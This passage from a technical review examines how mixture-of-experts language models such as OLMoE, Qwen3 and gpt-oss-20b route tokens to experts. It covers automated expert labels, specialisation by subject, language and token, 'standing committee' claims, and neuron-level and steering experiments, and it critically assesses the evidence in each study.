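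| Word-building | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | "amine" in "glutamine" | fragments that continue rare chemical terms |
| Grammar | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | "and" in "boots and the like" | "alike", "like" |
| Subject knowledge | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | legal and patent documents | "patents", "inventor" |
| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | symbols inside LaTeX formulas | closing brackets |
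| Very narrow topic | Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Iranian provinces and counties | place names, census phrases |

Herbst and colleagues conclude from this that experts are fine-grained task experts, rather than specialists in a broad subject or simple processors of particular tokens.

The last row shows what the labels leave out. Under a balanced load, each Qwen3 expert would process one token in 16, and text about Iranian local government is far rarer than that. An OLMoE expert with a balanced load would process about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, but its label and the positive examples used to test it come from 40 of some 62,500 snippets.

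A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is right about those 40 snippets either. The label for expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored 0.88. Herbst and colleagues looked more closely and concluded that the expert detects letter patterns such as "iy" and "uru" inside names. One of its top snippets is about the investment website GuruFocus.com. Scoring could not expose the mistake because most of the test snippets contained the same kinds of names as the snippets used to write the label.

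Some labels fail because they are too narrow. One OLMoE expert promotes ordinary verbs after words like "to" and "can", but its label covers only verbs of achievement and overcoming. The scorer accepted one of the ten true snippets, so the label scored 0.18. Other labels are so broad that they hardly describe anything. One is "General functional and technical vocabulary across diverse semantic domains and contexts", and about a third of the labels for layer 1 of OLMoE begin with "Mid-word".

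### Testing labels on new sentences

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels predict behaviour on new text, using 30 labelled experts from three layers of OLMoE. The language model wrote 20 test sentences from each label alone. Each sentence had a trigger word, at which the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. Herbst and colleagues then ranked the experts in the labelled expert's layer by direct logit attribution to the target.

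In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. OLMoE activates exactly eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so a top-eight rank means little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out in 80% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show selectivity, because a router with a balanced load would leave out any given expert on 87.5% of tokens. However, the router selected the expert far more consistently on sentences that fitted its label than on those written for other experts, so the labels do predict some of the places where an expert will be active.

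This is only half of the prediction test, because it can't show what else the expert does. Direct logit attribution also doesn't change the model, although Herbst and colleagues call their test causal.

They also measured specialisation without using labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, ranging from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones, and compared each expert's mix of clusters, $P_i$, with the average mix for its layer, $Q$:

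$$S_i = \tfrac12 D(P_i \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P_i + Q)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. $S_i$ is 0 if the expert's mix matches the layer's and 1 if the two have nothing in common. They calculated $S_i$ once for the tokens an expert receives and once for the tokens it promotes.

| OLMoE expert | Received tokens, 10 clusters | Received tokens, 5,000 clusters | Promoted tokens, 10 clusters | Promoted tokens, 5,000 clusters |
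|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Fragments of names (layer 9) | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with narrow clusters than with broad ones, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks. Part of that increase is automatic, though, because splitting a cluster can reveal differences between two mixes but never hide them. The low scores with ten clusters are better evidence of narrow tasks, because an expert that specialized in a broad subject should already score high there.

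The role-playing-game expert has a label that scored 0.82, and it promotes game terms such as "raid", "dungeon" and "Damage". But the tokens it receives are mostly common words like "and", "of" and "into", in nearly the same proportions as in the rest of the layer. The fragment expert's score for received tokens is one of the highest in the model, but it is still below 0.2. These figures ignore context, so "and" in a game manual counts the same as "and" in a recipe. Still, they give little support to the idea that the router sends each expert a recognisable group of tokens.

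### The superposed specialisation hypothesis

Lasy and colleagues use the term micro-domains for fine-grained categories of text, such as "anatomy" and "medical procedures" within medicine. Text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, the router gives an expert similar micro-domains, so one broader concept covers them all. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, named after superposition in neurons, the router gives it unrelated ones.

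Lasy and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect an expert to handle a collection of unrelated topics. One is that such topics rarely interfere with each other. A token is seldom about both bruises and electronic components, so an expert can hold the computations for both with little risk of conflict. Closely related topics are more likely to be active at once and interfere. The argument has some force, but related topics can also reuse the same computations, which favors putting them in the same expert. It isn't clear from theory alone which effect is stronger.

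Their other reason is load balancing, which can make a router spread tokens on one subject over many experts. This effect is strongest when each training batch covers only a few subjects, and OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens probably covered many.

To test the hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues needed to know what drives each expert's selection. They used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden states into features, and then estimated how much each feature helps an expert to be chosen. Let $s_i$ be the router's score for expert $i$, and let $\tau_i$ be the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects expert $i$ when the margin

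$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

is positive. A feature's contribution is the estimated fall in this margin if the feature were switched off. Lasy and colleagues ranked features by how much larger their positive contribution is, on average, when the router selects the expert than when it doesn't.

They took the 20 highest-ranked features for each expert, described each feature in words and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one domain should have all 20 features in one cluster. If the features were spread at random over 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy on average

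$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. The actual averages were 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Both are about two-thirds of the way from a single domain to chance. The experts are therefore more coherent than random collections, but a long way from having one subject each. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) also describes single experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B as responding to unrelated concepts.

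The value of 1 is a strict standard, because even a coherent domain such as law might cover several of the 50 clusters, such as citations, contracts and court names. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert. When two experts depend on the same group of related features, this rule can split the group between them and make both look more scattered than they are. However, real clusters differ in size, which lowers the number expected by chance below 16.6 and puts the experts closer to random.

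A deeper limitation is that the clusters group experts' inputs by meaning. An expert that performs one operation on many kinds of text, such as closing a bracket or finishing a fixed phrase, could depend on features from a dozen clusters. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether an expert's inputs all need the same kind of processing. Their test is therefore stronger evidence against experts that specialize in a single subject than against the task experts that Herbst and colleagues describe.

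### Explaining every selection

A useful description of an expert with many unrelated triggers has to list them. The RouterInterp method does this using the 45 most important features for each expert. For each feature, it gives a language model passages where the feature is active, including some where the router selects the expert and others where the router selects different experts. The language model then writes one combined description of the expert.

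The description of a randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another expert responds both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues scored the descriptions on 100 passages per expert. The router selected the expert for at least one token in 15 of the passages and for none in the other 85. A second language model read the description and judged which passages matched it.

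| Method | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| RouterInterp | 0.60 | 0.49 |

To check the scorer, two people judged 150 of the gpt-oss-20b passages. The language model agreed with them 86% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other (81%).

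RouterInterp does much better than the alternatives, but its descriptions are far from complete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64. The router never chose the expert in more than half of the passages that seemed to match its description, and the descriptions missed about a third of the passages where the router did choose the expert. Lengthening the descriptions helps less and less. Going from 25 features to 45 made the average description about 90 tokens longer but raised its score by only 0.03.

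### Why the two answers can both hold

The two studies' F1 scores aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ. Herbst and colleagues tested labels on equal numbers of matching and non-matching snippets, so always answering "yes" scores 0.67. The same strategy scores 0.26 in Lasy and colleagues' test.

The change in the mix of true and false snippets explains part of the gap between the two sets of results. Suppose a label leads the scorer to accept 80% of true snippets and 20% of false ones. With ten of each, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. With 15 true and 85 false snippets, the scorer accepts 12 true ones and 17 false ones, so precision drops to 0.41 and F1 to 0.55, even though the label is no worse.

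But Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31 on OLMoE in the new test, well below 0.55. Two other changes probably explain the rest of the gap. Lasy and colleagues told their scorer to be stricter and to reject a match based on the token alone. They also drew their positive passages from ordinary selections of each expert instead of its strongest ones, and for 19% of OLMoE's experts the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. No one has varied these two conditions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

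The role-playing-game expert shows how both accounts can be true of one expert. When its output is large, the text is usually about games, and the label fits. But most of the time the router sends it common words from all kinds of text, and the label doesn't help predict when. Explanations of sparse autoencoder features show a similar pattern. Islam and colleagues explained features from three MoE models in words and got average scores between 0.63 and 0.70. The scores were between 0.81 and 0.88 on the strongest activations alone.

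This leaves the question of what an expert contributes over all of its tokens, and not just at its peaks. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, studied this in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of an MoE layer. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the strength of any active feature splits exactly into one part per selected expert:

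$$f = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,\big(d \cdot E_i(x)\big) + b$$

where $d$ is the direction along which the autoencoder reads the feature and $b$ is a constant. Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share of the positive parts over 1.5 billion tokens. If an expert's average share of a feature was at least 20%, they counted the expert as dominating it.

Contributions were much more concentrated than routing weights. In layer 30, the expert with the largest routing weight had 23% of the total weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of that feature.

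Zhuo and colleagues then had a language model describe the features that each of the layer's 128 experts dominates. For an expert labelled as a Java specialist, 87% of the sampled features concerned Java, compared with 2% of features sampled from the other experts. The corresponding shares were 79% for an expert on web page design, 78% for one on geometry, and 59% for one on arithmetic and polynomials. Zhuo and colleagues chose these four experts as illustrations, so the share is probably lower for the average expert.

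Their list of all 128 labels is more mixed. Many name a single theme, such as "legal documents and proceedings" or "chemistry terminology and notation". But about a dozen join subjects with no obvious connection, including "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics" and "Python competitive programming and Star Wars". The true number may be higher, because each label was limited to nine words and the instructions were to drop minor themes that didn't fit.

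So even a description based on what experts contribute needs more than one theme for some experts. It is also incomplete, because the autoencoder failed to capture a quarter of the variation in layer 30's output, and nobody knows which themes are in that quarter. Zhuo and colleagues suggest removing an expert to see whether the features it dominates are the ones that degrade, but they have not tested this.

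## Do experts divide the work by subject or language?

Even when individual experts are too mixed for a single label, they can still divide the work broadly, with some mostly handling medicine and others mostly handling code. To test for this, researchers run texts of known subject or language through a model and compare where the router sends the tokens. Their conclusions range from "high specialization" to an "illusion of specialization", even for the same model, OLMoE.

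### OLMoE's preferences for kinds of text

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how strongly an expert $i$ specialises in a domain $D$ as the share of the domain's tokens that the router sends to it:

$$\text{specialization}(i, D) = \frac{N_{i,D}}{N_D}$$

If the router ignored domains, each OLMoE expert would receive about 12.5% of the tokens from any domain. On distinctive sources, such as scientific papers from arXiv and computer code from GitHub, many experts received far more or far less than that. One expert in the first layer received nearly all arXiv tokens. The shares were much more even on a broad crawl of web pages, and in Mixtral they stayed near chance on every source.

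These scores don't show what else an expert processes. arXiv papers supplied only about 0.5% of OLMoE's training data (21 billion of 4,060 billion tokens), so if the load were balanced, an expert that received all of them would still draw only about 4% of its tokens from arXiv. This helps explain why no OLMoE expert met Park and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires a twofold preference for one subject over every other.

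Muennighoff and colleagues also measured vocabulary specialization, the share of a token's occurrences for which a given expert is the router's top choice. In layer 7, one expert was the top choice for 95% of occurrences of "Iraq" and 92% of "Iran". Another was the top choice for 91% of occurrences of "brother" and 78% of "daughter", and a third expert was the top choice for many units of measurement.

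Specialization by subject and by word are connected. The expert for family words is among the three most active in its layer on books, while the expert for units is active on papers and code but rarely on books. If a router sent "daughter" to the same expert in every context, that expert would appear to specialize in novels because the word is common in them. Domain counts alone therefore can't show whether an expert specializes in a subject or in the words common to it.

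### Domain experts and driver experts

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, went beyond counting and changed the routing. They studied Mixtral and two smaller models, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, on three sets of text: television dialogue labelled by emotion, the MMLU exam, and school mathematics problems. They scored each expert's tie to a domain as

$$S_i(D) = \big(1 - H_i(D)\big)\,A_i(D)$$

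where $A_i(D)$ is how often the router selects the expert on that domain and $H_i(D)$ is the average of $-p \log p$, with $p$ the expert's routing weight. $H$ is supposed to be low when the router is certain. An expert with a high score is a "domain expert".

The formula is flawed because it makes an expert that dominates the layer's output look about as certain as one that barely contributes. A weight of 0.9 gives $-p \log p = 0.09$, and a weight of 0.02 gives 0.08. The discussion of the results also treats unusually low scores as signs of specialisation, which contradicts the definition. Mixtral would then be the most specialised of the three models, but Muennighoff and colleagues found almost no specialisation in it.

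Hu and colleagues call an expert a "driver expert" if changing its routing score by one unit strongly alters the model's predictions. They found that most experts had no strong tie to a domain, and that driver experts had the most influence in the middle layers.

They then multiplied the routing scores of domain or driver experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. On the emotion task, boosting Mixtral's domain experts raised accuracy from 51.4% to 54.6%, and boosting its drivers raised it to 56.9%. Weakening the domain experts and drivers lowered accuracy to 44.1% and 43.1%, respectively. On MMLU, no change was much larger than two percentage points.

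These results show that the chosen experts matter, but not that they matter because of their domain. Hu and colleagues did not reweight random experts or experts tied to a different domain for comparison, and weakening any set of frequently used experts might lower accuracy.

The mathematics results are also hard to trust. For all three models, boosting domain experts and boosting drivers gave accuracies identical to four decimal places. Weakening the two groups gave different results (78.1% and 75.2% in Mixtral), which suggests they contain different experts, so the table probably contains an error. The scores for the unmodified models are odd too. Hu and colleagues report 84.6% for DeepSeek-MoE and 81.2% for Qwen1.5-MoE, while Muennighoff and colleagues measured 18.5% and 13.5% for the same base models on the same benchmark.

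### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that experts hardly divide the work by subject. They say a small "standing committee" of experts in each layer does most of the processing on every subject. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 16 billion parameters, with 64 routed experts and two shared experts per layer.

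They sorted the 57 MMLU subjects into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain $\tau$ they calculated every expert's contribution index, which is its average routing weight:

$$c_{i,\tau} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_\tau}\big[\,g_i(x)\,\big]$$

They ranked the experts in each layer by this index, once per domain. An expert became a candidate for the committee if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains (at least eight of the nine). The committee consisted of the candidates for which no other candidate had both a higher average rank and less variation in rank.

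The domains shared nearly all their top experts. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between two domains' top-$k$ sets and the value expected if the sets were random. It also gives the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 when one expert receives all the weight.

| Model | Experts per layer ($N$) | Active per token ($k$) | Overlap between domains | Overlap by chance | Gini coefficient | $1 - k/N$ |
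|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

In the layers that Wang and colleagues highlight, committees have two to five members. The four-member committee in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite holds 70.5% of the routing weight. However, in the full results, seven of OLMoE's 16 layers have a committee of only one expert, and OLMoE's committees hold between 14.5% and 44% of the weight.

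Qwen3 has the largest pool of experts and the highest concentration, and Wang and colleagues suggest that larger pools strengthen the committee's dominance. If so, experts would become harder to interpret as models grow. But they compare only three models, one of which has a larger pool than the others, and the Gini coefficient is a poor way to compare them. If the same $k$ of $N$ experts shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would be $1 - k/N$, which is higher for Qwen3 because it activates a smaller share of its experts. All three models are close to their own value of $1 - k/N$, and Qwen3 exceeds its value by the least.

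### Reading the router at the last token

Unless they state otherwise, Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question. They don't print their prompt, but MMLU prompts commonly end with a fixed cue such as "Answer:". With a cue like that, the router would process the same token in all nine domains, always just before the model names an option. The domains could then share most of their experts at that token even if the router sent the words of a physics question and a law question to quite different experts.

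Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, considered using the last token's routing weights but averaged the weights over whole passages instead. They did this because they found that routing weights vary strongly from token to token, with part of speech, token type and position.

OLMoE's behaviour on ordinary text also suggests that the committee is not typical. In OLMoE's last layer, a committee of three experts holds 44% of the total routing weight. If the load were balanced, the router would select each expert for 12.5% of tokens, so three experts could hold at most 37.5%, even if each received all the weight whenever the router selected it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE uses its experts fairly evenly on general web text, so this committee probably doesn't dominate there.

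Wang and colleagues also ran a supplementary test on web text, which has no fixed ending. The test covered only DeepSeek-V2-Lite and used 1,000 passages in ten languages, grouped by language rather than subject. In the reported layers, they again found committees of one to four experts, which held between 12% and 66% of the weight. This is their best evidence that concentrated routing isn't just a product of exam prompts.

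However, most of the members were different. Experts from the same layer's MMLU committee filled only eight of the 28 committee places in the reported layers. Chance would give about one, but a committee that handled all text should have kept most of its members. Nine of the ten languages were not English, which may explain some of the concentration. Bandarkar and colleagues found that the router generally spreads non-English text over fewer experts than English text in the four models they studied.

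Membership also depends on how many experts the router chooses. When Wang and colleagues reduced that number in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the original committee members remained. When they raised it to 12, fewer than 30% did.

Wang and colleagues examined what the committee does by listing tokens that repeatedly activated the same members in at least three domains. The list included "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in", and they conclude that committees control reasoning and grammar while other experts supply subject knowledge. But such words occur in every subject, so a router that sent each word to a fixed expert would produce the same list.

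### Removing the committee

To test whether committees matter, Wang and colleagues suppressed one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and shared its routing weight among the remaining experts. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% when they suppressed the committee in an early layer, to 9% for a middle layer and to 3% for the last layer. The middle layer's committee is a single expert, so the drop to 9% came from removing one of 64 experts in one of 26 MoE layers.

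Suppressing a committee raised the share of questions with no answer from 3% to between 33% and 38%, which accounts for most of the lost correct answers. Even when the model did answer, its accuracy was well below the 25% expected from guessing if the suppressed committee was in one of the middle or late layers tested. With the last layer's committee suppressed, 3% of all responses were right and 59% were wrong, so only about one in 20 answers was correct. A model that had only lost its knowledge should do better, so the intervention probably damaged the model's ability to produce an answer in the required form, as one would expect if the committee handles the last token of a multiple-choice prompt.

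Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare committees with random experts or with other experts that the router uses equally often. Their test therefore shows that the committee experts are important for answering MMLU questions, but not that they are important because they belong to a stable, cross-subject group.

### Neurons that cross expert boundaries

Zhou and colleagues looked inside the experts. They measured how strongly each neuron contributes to a layer's output on a given kind of text. For neuron $j$ in expert $i$, the score on domain $D$ is

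$$I_{ij}(D) = \lVert w_{ij} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(g_i(t)\,a_{ij}(t)\big)^2}$$

where $a_{ij}(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $g_i(t)$ is the expert's routing weight (zero if the router doesn't select it), and $w_{ij}$ is the vector the neuron writes to the output. A neuron scores high if it is often strongly active in an expert that the router weights heavily.

They applied this to six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The texts covered chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. All except code came in two formats, multiple-choice questions and free text, which made nine groups of 128 documents. They split each group in half and picked the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half.

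If the choice of neurons reflects the domain and not just the particular documents, the sets from the two halves should contain many of the same neurons. They shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, depending on the model. Sets from different groups shared only 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random sets. In OLMoE, where each set has 4,096 neurons per layer, the two halves shared 74% and different groups shared 24%.

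Format accounts for some of the difference. Multiple-choice and free-text documents from the same domain shared only 35% of their neurons, averaged over several set sizes, so results from studies that use exams to represent subjects may partly reflect format. Neuron sets still differed clearly between domains when Zhou and colleagues compared texts in a single format, so format doesn't explain the whole result.

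They next looked at which experts contain a domain's neurons. For neurons in the top set for exactly one group, they calculated how over-represented each group was in each expert. If mathematics accounts for 10% of these neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert, that expert's enrichment for mathematics is 3. They call an expert enriched for a domain if this ratio is above 1 and unlikely to be due to chance. On average, 13% to 23% of experts were enriched for a given domain, and these experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons exclusive to it.

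The router tended to send enriched experts a larger share of tokens from their own domain than from others. The difference ranged from 4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE to 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, measured on the second half of each group's documents, which had not been used to identify the experts.

This agreement results partly from how neurons are scored. A neuron's score adds up over all the tokens its expert receives, so an expert that receives more mathematics will tend to score higher for mathematics. Zhou and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each score by the number of tokens the expert received. The median correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, so a fairly weak link remains.

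They also checked whether routing alone could explain why domains have different top neurons. Suppose an expert contains 100 of the top neurons for mathematics and 60 of the top neurons for medicine. If the domain affected only how much the layer uses the expert as a whole, the expert's neurons would keep the same order of importance, and all 60 would be among the 100. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap this would produce across a layer, and found that the actual overlap was between 20% and 75% of that figure. So even when two subjects use the same expert, they rely partly on different neurons within it.

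These results can reconcile the conflicting accounts of routing. An expert may contain many neurons for mathematics and fewer for medicine. The router sends it more mathematics than other experts receive, which appears as a preference when researchers compare its usage with chance. But it also gets plenty of medical text, so researchers looking for an expert devoted to one subject don't find one. Some overlap between domains also comes from common words that occur in all of them, as studies of token-level routing would predict. However, Zhou and colleagues report that most of the domain difference remains when they look only at those shared tokens.

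The router seems to settle early in training on which experts receive which tokens, and much of the later learning seems to reorganise the neurons inside those experts. Muennighoff and colleagues found that after 1% of OLMoE's training, up to 60% of its routing choices already matched those of the finished model. Zhou and colleagues found that the importance of neurons kept shifting long after that, with a rank correlation of only 0.34 between OLMoE's first and last saved versions from the main phase of training.

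Pruning gives some evidence that a model's abilities depend on which neurons are kept. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts. When they kept the neurons that scored highest over eleven groups of text, the model solved 4% of a set of programming problems. It solved 67% when they chose the neurons using only the five free-text groups.

This puts the division of labour at a level that is harder to interpret. "Medicine" is a broad label, and the set of 4,096 neurons it describes does not represent a single concept. The score also measures the size of a neuron's contribution, not what the neuron does. To find a model's medical knowledge, researchers would have to search many experts and separate the relevant neurons from the others in each one.

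### Experts that depend on the language

Languages allow a cleaner comparison than subjects because translation can keep the content the same. Bandarkar and colleagues compared how Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE route English sentences and their translations into 12 languages. For each layer, they averaged the routing weights over all tokens in a passage and measured the difference between the translation's average and the English one.

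Routing for other languages differed from routing for English by a large amount in the early layers, a small amount in the middle and a large amount again towards the end. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, whose training data was mainly English, it appeared for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. The better a model understood a language, the more closely its middle-layer routing for that language resembled its routing for English. In OLMoE's middle layers, a language's routing distance from English had a correlation of between −0.80 and −0.95 with the model's reading comprehension in that language.

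Mathematical and medical texts showed a weaker and opposite pattern, with routing that differed most from that of general text in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues also looked for experts that the router selected much more often on a subject or in a foreign language than on general English text. No expert in any of the four models met a threshold of 30 percentage points for both a subject and a foreign language. However, few experts pass so strict a threshold for either, so the lack of overlap could be partly due to chance.

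In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the role of language-exclusive experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of the expert's use, after adjusting for the amount of text in each language. They then barred the router from choosing one language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers and gave the model mathematics problems in eight languages.

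| Exclusive experts removed | Swahili: correct answers | Bengali: correct answers | French: correct answers | French: replies in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Early layers | 6.8% | 53.6% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Middle layers | 48.0% | 84.0% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Late layers | 20.4% | 72.4% | 88.0% | 3.6% |

Removing the early experts made the model misread problems in Swahili and Bengali. With the late ones removed instead, it still solved the French problems but almost never kept its reply in French. Chen and colleagues also measured the effect on other languages, a comparison the committee study lacked. Removing one language's experts lowered the average score in the other languages by only 1.2 points in the early layers and 0.3 in the late ones, so the damage was specific to the language.

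The small effect in the middle layers is less conclusive because those layers contain fewer exclusive experts, so the researchers removed fewer there. They also always removed a whole group of experts at once. The result therefore shows that certain groups serve certain languages, but an individual Swahili expert might still do many unrelated things within Swahili.

### Steering other languages towards English routing

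If the middle layers serve all languages, a model might do better in Bengali by using the experts it uses for English. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by identifying experts that the router favours on English mathematics problems and raising their router scores in the middle layers when the model worked in other languages. In Qwen3, they boosted 22 of the 3,584 experts in those layers, and average accuracy over ten languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0%. Average accuracy also rose from 57.5% to 58.9% in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9% to 71.5% in gpt-oss-20b.

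They report two different gains for Bengali in Qwen3. An overview figure shows the score rising from 77.6% to 82.4%, but the detailed results give a final score of 79.6%. The smaller gain amounts to five more correct answers out of 250, which is too few to rule out chance. Chen and colleagues steered the same model towards English with a different method and raised its score by 0.8 points in Bengali and 7.2 points in Swahili.

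The case for steering therefore rests on the average result across many languages and on which layers it works in. Bandarkar and colleagues found that steering layers even slightly outside the middle range made results worse, and Chen and colleagues also saw losses when they steered the early or late layers. But both groups' gains are small, and Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the strength of the intervention and the choice of experts separately for each model, which may have inflated their gains.

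In these studies, experts divide the work most clearly by language, but they may partly be dividing it by token. Chen and colleagues found that languages with related scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian, had similar routing. Bengali letters almost never appear in English text, so a router that responded only to the current token would separate the two languages in the first layer. French is harder to explain this way because it shares an alphabet and many tokens with English, yet it has its own experts in late layers. The router may still be responding to individual words, though. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the token the model is about to produce than on the one it has just read, and in a French reply the next token is usually part of a French word.

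## Does routing follow the token, its position or its meaning?

Languages and subjects differ in vocabulary, so a router could separate them by responding just to individual words. Pure token-level routing sends a token to the same experts whatever its context, so the best description of an expert is a list of words. Positional routing depends on where a token appears in the text. An expert might then handle tokens near the beginning, which may have little else in common. If models relied more on either kind of routing as they grew, that could explain why their experts become harder to interpret.

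### One word in two contexts

Suppose that "apple" is the fifth token of a recipe and the 500th token of a computer program. In each layer, gpt-oss-20b selects four of 32 experts for each token, so two random sets of four would share 0.5 experts on average. The table shows how many experts the two occurrences of "apple" should share if routing follows the token, its position or its meaning. The last row compares "apple" with "pear" in the same place in the same recipe.

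| Layer | Pair | Routing by token | Routing by position | Routing by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "apple" in the recipe and the program | 4 | few | close to 4 |
| Middle | "apple" in the recipe and the program | 4 | few | few |
| Last | "apple" in the recipe and the program | 4 | few | few |
| Middle | "apple" and "pear" in the recipe | the same as in any other text | 4 | most |

The first layer can't show whether routing follows the token or its meaning. Only one round of attention has taken place by then, so the hidden state still depends mainly on the token itself. The difference becomes visible in the middle layers.

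Wang and colleagues, in their paper on the myth of expert specialization, ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-20b, using "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The two occurrences shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. This rules out pure token-level routing for this word, but it doesn't show that routing follows meaning. Position may have contributed if "apple" stood at different places in the two texts. The next word may also matter, as it does in OLMoE's later layers. "Apple" before "pie" and "apple" before an equals sign could be routed to different experts for that reason alone. In the "bank" example from Ternovtsii and Bilak, the word comes third in both phrases, so position is unlikely to explain the difference.

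### Syntax and single words in early models

The idea that routers respond to words rather than topics comes largely from three early models.

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per MoE layer | Active per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MoE-L (2022) | 4.1B | 32 | 2 | 524 billion |
| OpenMoE-8B (2024) | 8B | 32 | 2 | 1.1 trillion |
| Mixtral-8x7B (2024) | 47B | 8 | 2 | not published |

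Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, traced tokens through an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder reads a text in which placeholder tokens mark missing passages, and its decoder writes those passages. Some encoder experts mainly processed punctuation, verbs, proper names, or articles and conjunctions. Zoph and colleagues say they selected these examples and that many other experts had no clear specialization.

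They found no meaningful specialization in the decoder, and they measured the contrast with the placeholder tokens. If a share $p_i$ of these tokens goes to expert $i$, the entropy of the routing is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and $e^H$ is roughly the number of experts that share the work. In the encoder, $H$ fell from 2.2 in the first MoE layer to 1.2 in the last, or from about nine experts to about three. In the decoder it was 3.4 in every layer, which means about 30 of the 32 experts.

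The decoder result probably comes from load balancing during training, which worked within groups of tokens. The decoder's groups were smaller (456 tokens compared with 2,048) and had a higher proportion of placeholders, so an expert devoted to placeholders would have upset the balance. Current language models have only a decoder, but they read ordinary text, so there is little reason to expect the same result in them. Load balancing may also explain why a multilingual version had no experts for particular languages. A group usually held only two to four sequences, so to keep the load even, every expert had to process whatever languages those sequences were in.

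Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, made the strongest case for token-level routing. They found that the router sent each common token, such as "ed" or "an", mostly to a few fixed experts, even though these tokens occur in many contexts. Similar tokens shared an expert. For example, "can", "will" and "would" went to one, and "have", "has" and "had" to another. Token-level routing also explained why one expert received much of the mathematics and code, and so appeared to specialise by subject. The tokens it received most often included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both.

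These routing patterns formed early. Xue and colleagues saved a version of the model after every 200 billion training tokens, and the routing of "ed" and "an" hardly differed between versions, even though the researchers changed both the data mix and the training task partway through.

They also tested for position by plotting how much each expert was used at different places in a sequence. Some experts were used more at certain positions, and usage was similar at neighbouring positions. But they did not hold the content fixed. Documents tend to open with titles and code files with import statements, so a router that responded only to words could produce the same plot.

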